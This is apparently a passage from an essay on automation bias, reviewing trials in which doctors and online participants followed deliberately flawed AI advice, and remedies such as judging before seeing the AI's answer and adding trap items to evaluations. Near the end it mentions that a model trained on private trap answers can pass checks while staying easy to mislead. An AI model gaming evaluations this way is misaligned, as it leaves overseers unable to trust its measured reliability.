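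Chatbots can have the same effect on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

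Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Since the flawed advice affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so the difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice.

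Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include such a group, and they used real lures. Their participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Some could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people:

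- People without the chatbot got 45.8% right.
- People with a chatbot that gave the right answer got 71.0%.
- People with a chatbot that gave the lure got 31.5%.

People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Many would have fallen for the lure without the chatbot, so the 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

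Citations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions before and after seeing an AI system's answers and citations. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the AI, and in only 8 of 23 when one did. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may account for some of the difference.

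*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much more reassuring result from a trial of AI assistance for pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists adopted its wrong output to their detriment in 12 of those 120. That is 0.2% of all readings, but 10% of the readings where the AI was wrong. The 10% rate is more relevant when someone can choose slides that the AI gets wrong.

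Habits may also affect how people question a chatbot. Liu, Karimnazarov and White (*Trapped by Expectations*, 2025) studied this effect, which they call functional fixedness, in 450 people who used ChatGPT for tasks such as comparing diets. Frequent users of search engines wrote structured queries and changed them little, while frequent users of voice assistants tended to give short commands. People wrote more detailed and varied prompts after a response fell short of their expectations.

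These are correlations, and the study didn't test whether the habits stopped anyone from finding a solution, so it uses the term loosely. The last finding is the most relevant to checking. If disappointment is what makes people try a different approach, a fluent wrong answer gives them no reason to, just as the smothered mate gave the chess players no reason to keep looking.

### Teams of people and models

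There is a good case for pairing a person with a model to check work. On riddles, people's errors mostly come from missing a trick, while models' errors mostly come from looking for one that isn't there. If their errors also differ on other work, each could catch mistakes the other misses, and their errors would be closer to independent than those of two leading models.

The trouble is that the person usually sees the model's answer. Suppose that a person and a model each miss 40% of traps, independently, and the person adopts the model's verdict half of the time without thinking. They then both miss

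0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 28%

of traps, compared with 16% if the person always judged alone. These figures are invented too, but people in Shaw and Nave's experiments followed wrong answers often enough to make the concern realistic.

Trials give mixed support for having doctors work with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but they did not clearly beat the AI alone. But these trials mostly measure average performance. A person who adds nothing on ordinary cases might still help on misleading ones if they judge those cases for themselves.

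Even then, comparing two independent answers only shows whether they disagree. Someone still has to work out which answer is right, and that person may find the lure convincing too.

### How well the remedies work

Researchers have measured several remedies, though mostly on people or models that were solving problems:

| Remedy | Who was tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Student teachers | With misleading advice, 1.9 times the odds of a right answer; with good advice, no clear difference |
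| Payment and feedback | Online participants with a chatbot | Followed wrong answers 58% of the time instead of 80% |
| Rewording the problem | Nine models on trivialised puzzles | 5 to 19 points more correct |
| A general warning | Models on altered Chinese problems | About 5 points more correct, but 3 fewer on the originals |

In Dong Yan's *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), student teachers in China chose a plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, half of them with misleading AI advice. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high if people judged before seeing it, which would raise a 40% success rate to about 56%. Agudo and colleagues likewise found, in mock criminal cases, that wrong AI support did more damage when people saw it before giving their own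 judgment.

Judging first may reduce accuracy when the advice is good. Dong Yan's best estimate was that it multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.82, although the data are also consistent with no reduction. If judging first gained 16 points on traps and lost 4 on everything else, it would be worthwhile only if more than a fifth of the items were traps, or if errors on traps were much more serious. Judging first also does not fully protect against bad advice. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's, and they still abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 17 of 48 cases.

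Another of Shaw and Nave's experiments tested payment and feedback. People earned 20 cents per right answer, plus a lottery entry, and learned at once whether they were right. Accuracy with a misleading chatbot rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. But accuracy without the chatbot rose more, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so the harm from the misleading chatbot did not shrink. Feedback is also hard to provide in real checking, because someone would already need to know the right answers.

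Changing the names and setting of a problem before passing it to a checker could help, because the problem would no longer resemble a famous one. None of these studies tried this with a checker, and whoever rewords the problem may introduce the mistake. For example, a model that rewrites the altered chameleon puzzle might change the 15 purple chameleons back to 13. The nearest evidence from Pham and colleagues is a method that splits a question into smaller ones before searching. It generally worked better than searching for the whole question, but adding search results by either method still lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

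General warnings seem to have little effect. The doctors in Pakistan took a course that was in effect a long warning, and flawed advice still hurt their performance, though without an untrained group we can't tell whether the course helped. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models told to pay attention to negation and scope still repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. A specific instruction can help far more, as when Ye told agents to switch tools after a failure, but the writer has to know what the trap is.

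Adding trap items to an evaluation doesn't improve a checker by itself, but it can reveal a 60% score on traps that the overall average hides. A developer needs a fair number of traps, since a measured score of 60% on 100 of them has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. Each trap should also have a matched sound version, as in the medical pairs behind the bias trap rate. Otherwise a checker that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

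Gorbett and colleagues offer a test that takes less work because it doesn't require known answers. It gives two checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error. But two checkers that accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent, so they pass. A strong lure would probably produce this result, which makes traps with known answers hard to replace. Developers also need to keep those traps private, because a model trained on the answers can pass while being just as easy to mislead.
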